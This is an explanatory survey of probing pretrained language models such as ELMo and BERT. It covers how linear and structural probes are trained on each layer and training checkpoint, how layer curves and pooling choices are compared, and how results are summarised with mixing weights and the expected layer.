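# Probing pretrained language models layer by layer and checkpoint by checkpoint

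## Layers, checkpoints and probes

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network holds in its internal vectors. A researcher runs sentences with known labels through a pretrained language model, records the vectors it computes, and trains a small separate classifier, the probe, to predict the labels from those vectors alone. The labels are usually linguistic, such as whether a word is a noun, whether a name belongs to a company, or whether "it" refers back to that company. Researchers use probes because they can't recognize a noun by looking at a vector of 768 numbers, and they can't tell from a good score on question answering which simpler properties of the text the model used.

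Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, dates the earliest such studies to about 2015, when researchers worked with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed vector whatever the sentence. The models of 2018 compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word at every layer, so researchers could ask at which layer a property becomes easy to predict. Once developers began to publish copies of a model saved partway through training, researchers could also ask at which stage of training the property appears. Researchers still ask both questions. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) takes as background that different linguistic properties peak at different layers, and *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) applies a probe at seven saved stages of the pretraining of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

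### From a sentence to a stack of vectors

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a starting vector. Each layer then computes a new vector for every token, mixing in information from other tokens. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. A 12-layer model produces 130 hidden states for a ten-token sentence, counting the starting vectors.

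Those starting vectors are layer 0. They contain no information from neighbouring words, so "bank" has the same vector beside "river" as beside "loan". A probe on layer 0 can use only information about the word itself, which is often a lot (most occurrences of "the" have the same part of speech). Scores at higher layers mean little until they are compared with the layer 0 score.

*Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) introduced ELMo, which has three layers in this numbering. Layer 0 builds a word's vector from its spelling. A convolutional network passes 2,048 filters over the word's characters, each filter responding to a short run of letters, and further steps reduce the result to 512 numbers. The model can therefore produce a vector for a word absent from its training text. Layers 1 and 2 are LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process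 a sentence one token at a time and carry a running state from each token to the next. ELMo has a forward LSTM, trained to predict the next token, and a backward one, trained to predict the previous token. At each layer the model joins the two 512-number states into a hidden state of 1,024 numbers. The two directions exchange no information before this join. A system built on ELMo receives a weighted average of the three layers, with weights learned for each task.

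In *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*, the same group (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) built bidirectional language models with four LSTM layers, six transformer layers or sixteen convolutional layers to see whether the architecture affects how information is spread across the layers.

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) used the transformer, which became the dominant design, for a model that became the standard subject of probing studies. In each BERT layer, an operation called attention compares a token's vector with the vectors of all tokens in the text, on both sides, and averages them with weights that depend on the comparison. A small feed-forward network then transforms the result at each position. BERT-base has 12 such layers, hidden states of 768 numbers and 110 million weights; BERT-large has 24 layers, hidden states of 1,024 numbers and 340 million weights. BERT's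 layer 0 is the sum of three learned vectors, which represent the word piece (from a vocabulary of 30,000), its position, and which of two text segments it belongs to. A probe on layer 0 may therefore detect a token's position, but not its neighboring tokens.

BERT learns mainly by filling in gaps. The training procedure selects 15% of the tokens and replaces 80% of those with a mask symbol; it replaces the rest with random tokens or leaves them unchanged. The model must predict the original tokens from the context on both sides. In a second training task, it predicts whether one stretch of text really followed another. Most later models, including Olmo 3, are transformers that predict the next token and cannot attend to later tokens. This matters for probing because, in "it is a global brand", a left-to-right model computes its hidden state for "it" without access to "brand" at any layer.

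Two bookkeeping details can alter a result. The first is how layers are counted. Hugging Face's software library, the most widely used, returns on request one array for the embeddings plus one for each layer, as its documentation page *Model outputs* describes. BERT-base therefore has 13 arrays, starting with layer 0, and a researcher who forgets the extra one shifts the whole layer curve by one. The second detail is that labels belong to words, but a word may consist of several tokens. Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, used the hidden state of a word's last token, while Devlin and colleagues used that of the first when they tagged names. In a left-to-right model, only the last token's hidden state covers the whole word.

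### One sentence, five tasks

A probing task is one labelled property that the probe has to predict. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) illustrates most of its tasks with the sentence "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand." Five common tasks are shown below.

| Probing task | Words whose vectors the probe receives | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
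| Part of speech | "brand" | noun |
| Dependency | "it" and "brand" | nominal subject |
| Named entity | "Disney" | organisation |
| Semantic role | "is" and "The important thing about Disney" | Arg1 |
| Coreference | "Disney" and "it" | true |

A dependency label names the grammatical relation between a word and its head, the word it attaches to. Tenney and colleagues' example comes from a different corpus: in "Atmosphere is always fun", "Atmosphere" is the subject of "fun". The dependency row above follows the same convention, so the head is "brand" and not the verb "is". Semantic roles describe who did what to whom. In "Mary pushed John", Mary is Arg0, the one who pushes, and John is Arg1, the one who gets pushed. Mary is still Arg0 in "John was pushed by Mary", although John is now the grammatical subject. The coreference task asks whether two mentions refer to the same thing. The corpus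 marks only pairs that do, so Tenney and colleagues generated negative examples by pairing up the other mentions.

The probe is given the right words and only has to predict the label. A parser also has to find the words, so a probe's score of 95% is not comparable to a parser's. The probe's only input is the hidden states for those words. Whether "it" means Disney depends on the rest of the sentence, which can reach the probe only through the hidden states for "it" and "Disney".

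### Training the probe

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix with one row per label, adds a constant for each label, and predicts the label with the highest score. For 45 part-of-speech tags, a linear probe on BERT-base has about 35,000 parameters, compared with 110 million in the model itself. Liu and colleagues used linear probes for their main comparison. Tenney and colleagues first condensed each phrase of several tokens into one vector, then applied a small two-layer network.

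The language model's weights stay frozen while the probe trains, so errors on the labels change only the probe. If the weights could change too, the score would measure how well the model can learn the task rather than what its vectors already contained. Freezing also reduces computation, because the researcher can run the model over the labelled sentences once, store the hidden states from every layer, and reuse them for as many probes as needed.

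To make a layer curve, researchers train a new probe on each layer's hidden states, score it on held-out sentences, and plot the scores against layer number. For a curve over time, they keep the layer fixed and vary the model checkpoint. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* does this at layer 24 of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, using a nine-way linear classifier trained to identify which of nine sentences the experimenters injected into the model's internal vectors.

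Belinkov writes the score as a function of the probe, the model, the data used to train the model, and the labelled data used to train the probe. A layer curve for one model should hold all four fixed and vary only the layer. A curve over training stages varies both the model and the amount of data it was trained on. If anything else differs between two points on a curve, such as the size of the probe, a difference in score can't be attributed to the layer or training stage alone.

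### Three clocks

An epoch is one pass through a training set, but authors in this literature use the word for three kinds of training. Pretraining is the long run on raw text that produces the language model. Fine-tuning then adjusts the model's weights on a particular task or type of text. Probe training adjusts only the probe and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

A claim such as "syntax appears after ten epochs" is unclear unless the reader knows which training it refers to. The ELMo paper includes epoch counts for several kinds of training. Peters and colleagues pretrained for 10 epochs on a corpus of about 30 million sentences. For some tasks, they then fine-tuned the language model for one epoch on the task's text, ignoring the labels. They also report that a semantic role system needed 486 epochs to reach its best score without ELMo, and passed that score by epoch 10 with it.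 Those last two figures are for training a separate network on top of frozen vectors, as a probe's epochs are. For BERT, Devlin and colleagues recommend two to four epochs of fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues trained their probes for up to 50 epochs, stopping early when the score no longer improved.

Newer models have more training stages. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens of selected data, then a stage of 50 or 100 billion tokens for handling long documents. Post-training follows, with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts post-training at 45 billion tokens. The released "base" model has already been through midtraining and the long-document stage, so if a probe's score jumps between the last pretraining checkpoint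 and the base model, the change of data is as plausible a cause as the extra training.

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at some point in training. Developers usually label it by pretraining step, where one step is a single update of the weights on one batch of text. The same step number can mark different fractions of pretraining in different models. *How2Everything* (2026) lists OLMo 2 checkpoints, and the last one from pretraining is at step 1,907,359 for the 1-billion-parameter model and step 928,646 for the 7-billion-parameter model, so step 100,000 is about 5% of the way through the first run and 11% through the second. The list gives no step numbers for midtraining and post-training checkpoints.

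Tokens are a better common unit, and the conversion takes one multiplication. The example to use is the suite of 16 left-to-right models that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, released for exactly this sort of study. Each batch holds 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens:

- tokens per step: 1,024 × 2,048 = 2,097,152
- tokens in the whole run of 143,000 steps: about 300 billion
- passes through the full training text of 334 billion tokens: about 0.9
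- passes through the version with near-duplicates removed, 207 billion tokens: about 1.5

Step 143,000 is less than one epoch for half of the Pythia models and about one and a half epochs for the half trained on deduplicated text. Dividing the size of the deduplicated text by the number of tokens per step puts the end of the first epoch near step 98,700, but *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) assigns the last 48,000 steps to the second epoch, which puts the boundary at step 95,000. If an argument depends on the boundary, it is safer to count with the data loader that Biderman and colleagues supply.

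Devlin and colleagues report that BERT was pretrained for about 40 epochs over 3.3 billion words, which may be a large overestimate. They calculated this from a million steps of 256 sequences of 512 tokens each, but they also mention that 90% of the steps used sequences of only 128 tokens. If the batch stayed at 256 sequences, the total falls from 128 billion tokens to about 43 billion, or roughly 13 epochs.

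The spacing of checkpoints limits what a curve over time can show. Pythia has 154 checkpoints per model: one at initialisation, one every 1,000 steps, and ten extra at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512. Without those ten, the first trained checkpoint would come after 2.1 billion tokens, nearly two thirds of the size of BERT's corpus, and the curve could not show when in that interval a model learned something.

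### From a high score to "encoded"

Liu and colleagues state that if a simple classifier can predict a property of a word from its vector alone, it is reasonable to conclude that the vector encodes the property. By the same reasoning, a peak in the classifier's performance at layer 6 would mean that the model represents the property best there, and a rise in performance across checkpoints would show when the model learned it.

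Liu and colleagues point out that a low score may mean either that the information is missing or that the probe is too simple to extract it. When they replaced the linear probe on ELMo with a larger network, the score for detecting grammatical errors rose from 29 to 47 with no change to ELMo itself.

High scores need checking too, because a probe can memorise which label goes with which word, and its accuracy then reflects what the probe has learned more than what the model has. Even when the information is in the vector, the model may not use it to make predictions. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) repeats this warning from Belinkov, then compares what probes extract about analogies with what the same models answer when prompted.

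## Running one probe per layer: results for ELMo and BERT

The layer where a probe performs best can shift by a few layers depending on the task, the probe's settings, and how the researcher reduces a word, phrase or sentence to one vector. The best-known studies of ELMo and BERT differ on all three.

### Choosing the task and the probe settings

A task is of little use if the word alone gives away the label. Blevins, Levy and Zettlemoyer (2018), in *Deep RNNs Encode Soft Hierarchical Syntax*, built four tasks of increasing difficulty from phrase-structure trees. For each word, the probe predicts the part of speech and the labels of the three phrases above it, called the parent, grandparent and great-grandparent. For "mat" in "the dog on the mat", the parent is the noun phrase "the mat", the grandparent is the prepositional phrase "on the mat", and the great-grandparent is the whole noun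 phrase. Always guessing a word's most frequent label gives 88.0% accuracy on part of speech and 81.9% on parents, but only 54.2% on grandparents and 45.1% on great-grandparents, so the harder tasks leave more room for layers to differ.

The probe's sentences should also be new to the language model. Blevins and colleagues trained their language models on one portion of a corpus, trained their probes on a second, and scored the probes on a third. Researchers who probe a downloaded model can rarely separate the data this way. Ravishankar, Gökırmak and colleagues (2019), in *Multilingual Probing of Deep Pre-Trained Contextual Encoders*, took their sentences from Wikipedia and acknowledged that the pretraining data for all their models included Wikipedia.

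It also helps to read some of the labels, because they can be wrong. Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021), in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, found that a popular dataset for predicting whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural labels Zeus, Lois and Justus as plural. A probe could do well on such examples by detecting a final "s". They left the task out of their analysis.

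The simplest policy is to use the same probe settings at every layer. Liu and colleagues used one learning rate throughout, and Ravishankar and colleagues fixed a small network with 50 hidden units. In *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) instead searched for the best settings at each layer. A search avoids underrating a layer whose vectors suit a different learning rate, but it can also give some layers a more powerful probe than others. A reasonable compromise is to fix the probe's size and tune only the learning rate and regularisation, using data separate from the test set.

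### One vector for a word, a phrase or a sentence

When the model has split a word into pieces, the probe can receive the first piece, the last piece, the average, or a weighted average whose weights it learns. *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference* (2021) compares these and several combinations. The last piece is attractive for English grammar because endings such as "-s" and "-ed" mark number and tense. The average uses every piece, but *Impact of Subword Pooling Strategy on Cross-lingual Event Detection* (2023) criticizes it for giving them equal importance and proposes learned weights instead. The drawback of learned weights in probing is that they add trained parameters to the probe.

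The choice between averaging a word's pieces and using only the first may matter little in the higher layers. In *Transition-based Abstract Meaning Representation Parsing with Contextual Embeddings* (2022), a classifier on the second-to-last layer of RoBERTa-large, a close relative of BERT, scored 77.3% with the average and 76.9% with the first piece. But at layer 0 the pieces have exchanged no information, so the first piece of a split plural contains no information about the ending. Using first pieces will therefore lower accuracy at the start of the curve and make the later rise look steeper.

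To represent a phrase, Peters and colleagues joined four vectors: the hidden state of the first token, that of the last token, their element-by-element product, and their difference. If each hidden state has 1,024 numbers, the probe receives 4,096. For pairs of words, Liu and colleagues used the two hidden states and their product. The product matters for a linear probe because, without it, the probe can only add a score for the first word to a score for the second, so it can't detect that the two words match.

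Probes of whole sentences have the widest choice of which vector to use. BERT's input format puts a special classification token before the text, and Jawahar and colleagues take their sentence vectors from that token. The main alternative is to average all tokens. For a linear probe, averaging the tokens' raw scores gives the same result as scoring the averaged hidden state. In a left-to-right model, the first token's hidden state doesn't depend on the rest of the text, so current work usually uses the last token or an average. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses both, along with a learned weighted average. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares the last token with pooling over all tokens, and taking the maximum over tokens did worse than the last token in every case.

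### Word-level curves

Peters and colleagues began their comparison of three architectures by testing layer 0 on analogies. The layer 0 vectors solved 74% to 87% of grammatical analogies, such as "bird" is to "birds" as "goat" is to "goats". On semantic analogies, such as "Athens" is to "Greece" as "Oslo" is to "Norway", they solved 11.5% in the LSTM, 26.3% in the convolutional model and 48.8% in the transformer, while GloVe, a set of static word vectors, solved 79.2%. Peters and colleagues conclude that layer 0 encodes morphology and little meaning. That is fair for the LSTM, but it understates how much meaning layer 0 encodes in the transformer, where the vectors solved nearly half of the semantic analogies.

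In the higher layers, they trained linear probes for part of speech and for phrase structure. The phrase-structure probe labels every possible span, and a further step reconciles overlapping spans into a valid tree. Their coreference test trains no probe. For each of 904 sentences containing a pronoun and the phrase it refers to, the test subtracts the average vector of the pronoun's immediate phrase from the pronoun's hidden state, then picks the most similar earlier noun that agrees in number. Choosing the first noun that agrees in number would be right 47% of the time.

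| Best layer in Peters and colleagues (score) | LSTM, 4 layers | Transformer, 6 layers | Convolutional, 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (accuracy) | 1 (97.4) | 2 (97.4) | 3 (97.2) |
| Phrase structure (F1) | 1 (80.8) | 4 (79.2) | 9 (78.6) |
| Pronoun coreference (accuracy) | 4 (52.0) | 4 (56.7) | 12 (52.4) |

In all three columns, part of speech never peaks at a higher layer than phrase structure, and phrase structure never peaks at a higher layer than coreference. Only in the convolutional model do the three tasks peak at different layers. The curves differ greatly in height. The part-of-speech scores of all four LSTM layers lie within 0.8 points of each other, while the lowest two LSTM layers score below the 47% baseline on pronouns.

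Liu and colleagues' appendix gives linear-probe scores for every layer of six models, so we can ask the same question about BERT. The table below lists the best layer for four of the models. The "ELMo transformer" is the six-layer model from Peters and colleagues.

| Best layer in Liu and colleagues | ELMo, 4 LSTM layers | ELMo transformer, 6 layers | BERT-base, 12 layers | BERT-large, 24 layers |
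|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, newspaper text | 1 | 1 | 6 | 13 and 14 |
| Part of speech, web text | 1 | 2 | 8 | 15 |
| Parent phrase | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Grandparent phrase | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
| Great-grandparent phrase | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
| Dependency label, newspaper text | 1 | 2 and 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Named entity | 4 | 5 | 9 | 17 |
| Coreference | 0 | 2 | 11 | 21 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the first LSTM layer is the most transferable, doing best across a wide range of tasks, and that the best transformer layer varies by task but is usually near the middle. Averaged over nine tasks, the original ELMo scores 64.4 at layer 0, 79.1 at layer 1 and 77.7 at layer 2. Layer 1 also scores highest on part of speech, but layer 2 does better after the score is corrected for what the probe can memorise.

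This pattern depends on pretraining data as well as architecture. When Liu and colleagues pretrained the same network only on the Penn Treebank, a parsed corpus of about 40,000 sentences, layer 0 was the best single layer. It scored 66.5, while the two layers above it scored 65.9 and 65.8.

The table also shows that the locations of some peaks are uncertain, so no argument should rest on small gaps. BERT-base does best on part of speech at layer 6 for newspaper text and at layer 8 for web text, but on web text the two layers differ by only 0.06 points. Peters and colleagues put the transformer's part-of-speech peak at layer 2, while Liu and colleagues, probing the same model on the same treebank, put it at layer 1.

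The two papers disagree more seriously about coreference. In Peters and colleagues' test, the four-layer LSTM improves towards the top, from 46.5% at layer 1 to 52.0% at layer 4. In Liu and colleagues' test, it gets worse at every layer, from 73.6% at layer 0 to 68.4% at layer 4. The difference probably comes from the task. Peters and colleagues used only pronouns, whose spelling gives almost no clue to what they refer to. Liu and colleagues included other mentions, and two mentions of "Disney" are easy to match from the word alone, which favours layer 0. In BERT-base, their coreference curve is almost flat, rising by 2 points over the whole network. In BERT-large, it stays between 73% and 76% up to layer 17, then climbs to 81.1% at layer 21, well after the syntactic tasks have peaked. This is the best evidence in these tables that coreference is resolved late in the network.

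### Does higher structure need deeper layers?

Blevins and colleagues asked whether labels higher in the parse tree are easiest to predict from deeper layers. They probed recurrent networks trained for dependency parsing, semantic role labelling, translation and language modelling. In the semantic role network, the best layer is 1 for part of speech, 2 for the parent's label, and 3 for the grandparent's and great-grandparent's. In the translation network, the best layers range from 1 to 4. They report that depth in the network corresponds to depth in the tree for every kind of training, but their language model results support this less well, because all four tasks peak at layer 2.

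BERT fits the idea better. The newspaper-text rows of the previous table show layers 6, 7, 8 and 8 for BERT-base, and the progression for BERT-large is similar. *Derivational Probing* (2025) found that in both sizes of BERT, small units such as subject and object phrases tend to emerge in lower layers than the structure of the whole sentence. But the differences in Liu and colleagues' tables are only a layer or two, so "bottom-up" describes a tendency within the middle of the network.

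Predicting one label at a time can't show whether the hidden states contain a whole parse tree. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, designed a probe for that. In a dependency tree, the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In "the dog barked", "the" is one link from "dog" and two from "barked". The probe learns a single matrix B, and its estimate of the distance between words i and j is

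‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the hidden states of the two words. Training adjusts B to bring this squared distance as close as possible to the number of links, for all pairs of words in all training sentences. To recover a tree, Hewitt and Manning connect the words of a new sentence so that the total predicted distance is as small as possible, then count how many links match the true tree, ignoring direction.

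ELMo does best at layer 1, with 77.0% of links correct. BERT-base reaches 79.8% at layer 7 and BERT-large 82.5% at layer 15. Linking each word to the next gives 48.9%, and ELMo's layer 0 gives 26.8%. The strongest baseline, which passes layer 0 through an LSTM with random weights, gives 59.8%. So a good part of the score requires no pretraining of the contextual layers, but ELMo still scores 17 points higher. Increasing the output of B beyond 64 or 128 dimensions doesn't improve the score, so the syntactic information this probe uses takes up a small part of the hidden state.

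A companion probe predicts each word's depth in the tree from the squared length of its transformed vector. For BERT-large, layer 16 is better than layer 15 at identifying the root of the sentence (90.1% against 89.4%), but layer 15 is better at recovering links. The choice of metric therefore moves the best layer by one, even with the same model and corpus. Reassuringly, these peaks at layers 1, 7 and 15 are still within one layer of the peaks Liu and colleagues found for dependency labels with a quite different probe. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of early work on BERT, reports a wide consensus that syntactic information is most prominent in the middle layers.

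### Ten sentence-level tasks in BERT

Jawahar and colleagues wrote the most quoted summary of BERT's layers, which places surface features at the bottom, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. They trained probes on ten existing sentence-level tasks, using the classification token of BERT-base. They also trained probes on a BERT with random weights to measure what the probes could achieve without pretraining. The last column below gives the layer where the pretrained model outperforms the random one by the most.

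| Task | Group | Best layer (accuracy) | Layer 12 accuracy | Largest gain over random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | surface | 3 (96.2) | 69.5 | 3 |
| Which of 1,000 words occurs | surface | 4 (69.8) | 49.1 | 4 |
| Depth of parse tree | syntactic | 6 (41.3) | 34.7 | 6 |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | syntactic | 7 (84.1) | 76.5 | 9 and 10 |
| Two adjacent words swapped | syntactic | 9 (87.0) | 86.4 | 9 |
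| Tense of main verb | semantic | 9 (90.0) | 89.5 | 9 |
| Number of subject | semantic | 6 (88.1) | 84.0 | 9 |
| Number of object | semantic | 7 (82.2) | 78.7 | 1 |
| Noun or verb replaced | semantic | 12 (65.2) | 65.2 | 12 |
| Two clauses swapped | semantic | 9 (78.7) | 74.9 | 9 |

The surface tasks peak early, but the line between syntax and semantics is much harder to find. Subject number and object number peak at layers 6 and 7, the same layers as two of the syntactic tasks, and only the replaced-word task peaks at the top. *A Primer in BERTology* calls the conclusion surprising for this reason. The grouping of tasks is also debatable, since subject number is at least as much a matter of grammar as of meaning. Tense has no clear peak, with every layer from 5 to 12 scoring between 89.5% and 90.0%. A later statistical reanalysis of this study examined which differences between layers are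 real.

When the pretrained model is compared with one that has random weights, the peak for object number moves from layer 7 to layer 1, because the random model scores only 50.4% at layer 1 and more than 60% at layers 2 to 12. For sentence length, the random model scores about 91% at layer 12, 21 points more than the pretrained one. Pretraining makes sentence length harder to read from the classification token in the upper layers.

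Jawahar and colleagues grouped phrase vectors into clusters and measured how well the clusters matched phrase types, on a scale from 0 to 1. The match fell from 0.38 at layer 1 to 0.19 at layer 12, so they concluded that phrase information is strongest in the low layers. Liu and colleagues found the opposite trend with a linear probe on the same chunking corpus. The probe's score rose from 75.6 at layer 1 to 92.6 at layer 7. Both results can be right, because clustering depends mostly on whatever varies most in the vectors, while a trained probe can pick out a property that accounts for little of the variation.

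The other experiment tested subject-verb agreement with misleading nouns between the subject and the verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet are", where "cabinet" is singular. Without such nouns, accuracy was above 90% at every layer. With four of them, it was 20% at layer 1 and 48.9% at layer 9, the best layer. Depth helps with long-distance agreement, but even the best layer did no better than chance on the hardest sentences.

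Despite these qualifications, *Towards Explainability of SLMs by investigating Token Level Activation* (2026) still uses the three-part summary to justify studying only layer 8 of BERT. It also lists part of speech among the surface features of layers 1 to 5, but Jawahar and colleagues didn't test part of speech, and in Liu and colleagues' tables probe performance on it peaks at layer 6 or 8.

### Why scores often fall in the last layers

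Most of these curves peak before the top layer and then decline. In BERT-large, part-of-speech accuracy on newspaper text falls from a peak of 96.7% to 92.6% at layer 24, with most of the loss in the last four layers. The usual explanation is that the last layers specialise in the pretraining task. The forward LSTM in ELMo, for instance, uses its top hidden state at the word "it" to predict the next word. Features of "it" that don't help with that prediction take up space in a fixed-size vector.

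Liu and colleagues treated language modelling as a probing task. They trained a new output classifier on the frozen hidden states of each layer in the ELMo models to predict the neighbouring tokens, using 6.2 million tokens of held-out news text. In the LSTM models, predictions generally improved from one layer to the next, although layers 1 and 2 of the four-layer model were about equal. Layers that were better at language modelling tended to be worse at the linguistic tasks. In the transformer, the top layer was also the best at language modelling, but the middle layers showed no steady trend.

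The networks of Blevins and colleagues are a useful comparison because their training objectives differ. In the semantic role network, part-of-speech accuracy falls from 90.6% at layer 1 to 53.9% at layer 4, far below the 88.0% from guessing each word's most common label. In the dependency parser, accuracy at predicting whether two words are linked keeps rising, to 95% at the last layer. These results suggest that the last layer keeps information useful for its training objective and loses other information, but the networks also differ in architecture and training data, so this is not a controlled test.

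For BERT, the explanation rests mostly on analogy with ELMo. Liu and colleagues left BERT out of the language-modelling experiment because its pretraining code was not public. *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, conjectures that the last transformer layers specialise. The argument is also less direct than for ELMo, because BERT predicts the token at the same position, and that token's part of speech ought to help. Like any low score, a falling score may also reflect the limits of a linear probe.

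### How pooling changes a curve

At layer 0, the classification token has the same vector in every sentence, so every probe that reads the sentence from this token must start at chance. The rising part of the curve then reflects both when BERT computes a property and when attention carries it to that token.

Mohebbi and colleagues repeated five of the ten tasks using the average of all the other tokens instead of the classification token. For detecting two swapped words, the average scores 84% at layer 3, while the classification token scores 65%. If onset is defined as the first layer above 80%, it is layer 3 with the average and layer 5 with the classification token. The average stays at 91% from layer 7 to layer 10, so the peak at layer 9 also disappears. Averaging has almost no effect on the results for tense above layer 4. For swapped clauses, it lowers the score by up to 4 points from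 layer 8 upwards.

To see which tokens were responsible, the experimenters computed how strongly each token's hidden state pushed the probe towards the correct answer. The score multiplies the hidden state by the gradient of the correct label's probability with respect to the averaged vector. For swapped words, the swapped tokens scored highly, and swapping words in a normal sentence changed their hidden states more than those of other tokens. For swapped clauses, the important tokens were "and" and "but". The word pieces "s" and "ed" mattered for tense, "s" and the articles mattered for object number, and full stops and the separator token at the end mattered for sentence length in the upper layers. BERT stores much of this "sentence-level" information at particular tokens. An average includes those tokens directly, while the classification token receives their information only through attention.

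Differences in pooling can also be mistaken for differences between models. Ravishankar and colleagues averaged ELMo's token representations but used only the classification token for BERT. Their BERT probes scored close to zero at identifying which word a sentence contained, and they inferred that recurrent networks retain such low-level information better than attention does. Jawahar and colleagues got 69.8% on the English version of that task, using tuned probes on the classification token of a monolingual BERT. The near-zero scores therefore can't be a general property of transformers, and a fair comparison with ELMo would need the same pooling for both models.

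## Summarising a layer curve in one number

Probing eight tasks on BERT-base produces 104 scores, so researchers usually reduce each layer curve to one number and compare tasks by that number. The simplest choice, still common, is the layer with the highest score. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) searches for the best place to probe in nine models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, and recommends probing at 60% of the model's depth when a search is impractical.

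The best layer depends only on the curve's peak. If the curve is nearly flat there, as it is for BERT-base on part of speech in web text, a tiny change in the scores could move the best layer by two. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) proposed two summaries that use every layer.

### Mixing weights and the centre of gravity

For the first summary, the researcher trains a single probe on a weighted average of all the layers and lets training choose the weights. The method comes from ELMo. The probe's input for token i is

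mixed hᵢ = γ · [s(0)·hᵢ(0) + s(1)·hᵢ(1) + … + s(L)·hᵢ(L)]

where hᵢ(ℓ) is the token's hidden state at layer ℓ and L is the top layer. The mixing weights s(ℓ) are positive and sum to one, because a softmax function computes them from one trained number per layer. The factor γ is another trained number, which scales the whole vector. For BERT-large, the mixture adds only 26 parameters to the probe.

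The centre of gravity is the average layer number under these weights:

centre of gravity = Σ ℓ · s(ℓ), for ℓ = 0 to L

Tenney and colleagues interpret a large weight on a layer as evidence that it contains more information about the task, and a high centre of gravity as evidence that the information is in the higher layers.

### Cumulative scoring and the expected layer

Mixing weights come from the probe's training data and can't show at which layer an example becomes solvable. Single-layer probes can't fully show it either, since the information may be spread over several layers, or the model may discard it higher up. The second summary therefore uses a series of probes. The first receives layer 0, the next a learned mixture of layers 0 and 1, the next a mixture of layers 0 to 2, and so on. Each probe has access to one more layer than the one before, with almost no extra parameters. The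 gain from layer ℓ is

Δ(ℓ) = Score(ℓ) − Score(ℓ−1)

and the expected layer is the average layer number weighted by these gains:

expected layer = Σ ℓ · Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ), for ℓ = 1 to L

The formula deliberately leaves out layer 0, so examples that the probe can solve from the word alone don't count towards any layer. Examples that it still gets wrong with all the layers don't count either. The result is approximately the layer at which the probe first labels an example correctly, among the examples that context helps to solve.

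A made-up model with four layers above the embeddings shows how far apart the three summaries can be.

| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of a single-layer probe | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Cumulative score | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Gain | – | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Mixing weight | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

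- best single layer: 3
- centre of gravity: 0 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.15 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.30 + 4 × 0.20 = 2.35
- expected layer: (1 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.04 + 3 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.00) / 0.15 = 0.21 / 0.15 = 1.4

"This task sits at layer n" could mean layer 3, 2.35 or 1.4, depending on how the curve was summarised, so readers need to know which summary was used.

The expected layer is sensitive to the last few scores, because the formula multiplies late gains by large layer numbers. In the example, a final cumulative score of 0.94 would lower the expected layer to 1.2, and a score of 0.96 would raise it to 1.6. The effect is larger in deeper models. In a 24-layer model whose score rises by 15 points in total and whose expected layer is 6, a score one point lower at layer 24 would reduce the expected layer to 4.7.

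Tenney and colleagues saw drops in the last one or two layers of BERT-large, although a probe with more layers available should in principle never do worse. They attributed the drops to the probe overfitting to distracting features. De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, found similar drops in a Dutch BERT and in multilingual BERT, and also suspected overfitting. It is therefore worth checking how much the result changes across random seeds.

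Cumulative scoring also hides the drop that many single-layer curves show in the top layers. *Derivational Probing* combines Hewitt and Manning's tree-distance probe with cumulative mixing, and its scores level off in BERT's middle layers without the usual decline afterwards. The paper attributes this to the mixing, since a probe at layer 12 can still use information from layer 7. De Vries and colleagues ran both kinds of probe and found that at some layers the single-layer score fell while the cumulative score rose, which suggests that those layers added some useful information but lost other information.

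### Eight tasks on BERT-large

Tenney and colleagues applied both summaries to the 24-layer BERT-large, with its weights frozen. They used the five tasks from the Disney example (part of speech, dependency, named entity, semantic role and coreference) and three more. The constituent task is to identify the type of a phrase, such as noun phrase. Relation classification is to identify how two things are related; in "NASA Kepler mission sends names into space", the names are an entity and space is their destination. The semantic proto-role task is to identify finer properties of a participant in an event, such as whether it was aware of what was happening. All eight tasks use F1 as the metric.

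Both summaries put five of the tasks in the same order: part of speech, constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The "classical pipeline" of the title refers to older language-processing systems, which ran separate programs in roughly this order, each using the output of the one before. Tenney and colleagues found the same general order in the 12-layer BERT-base.

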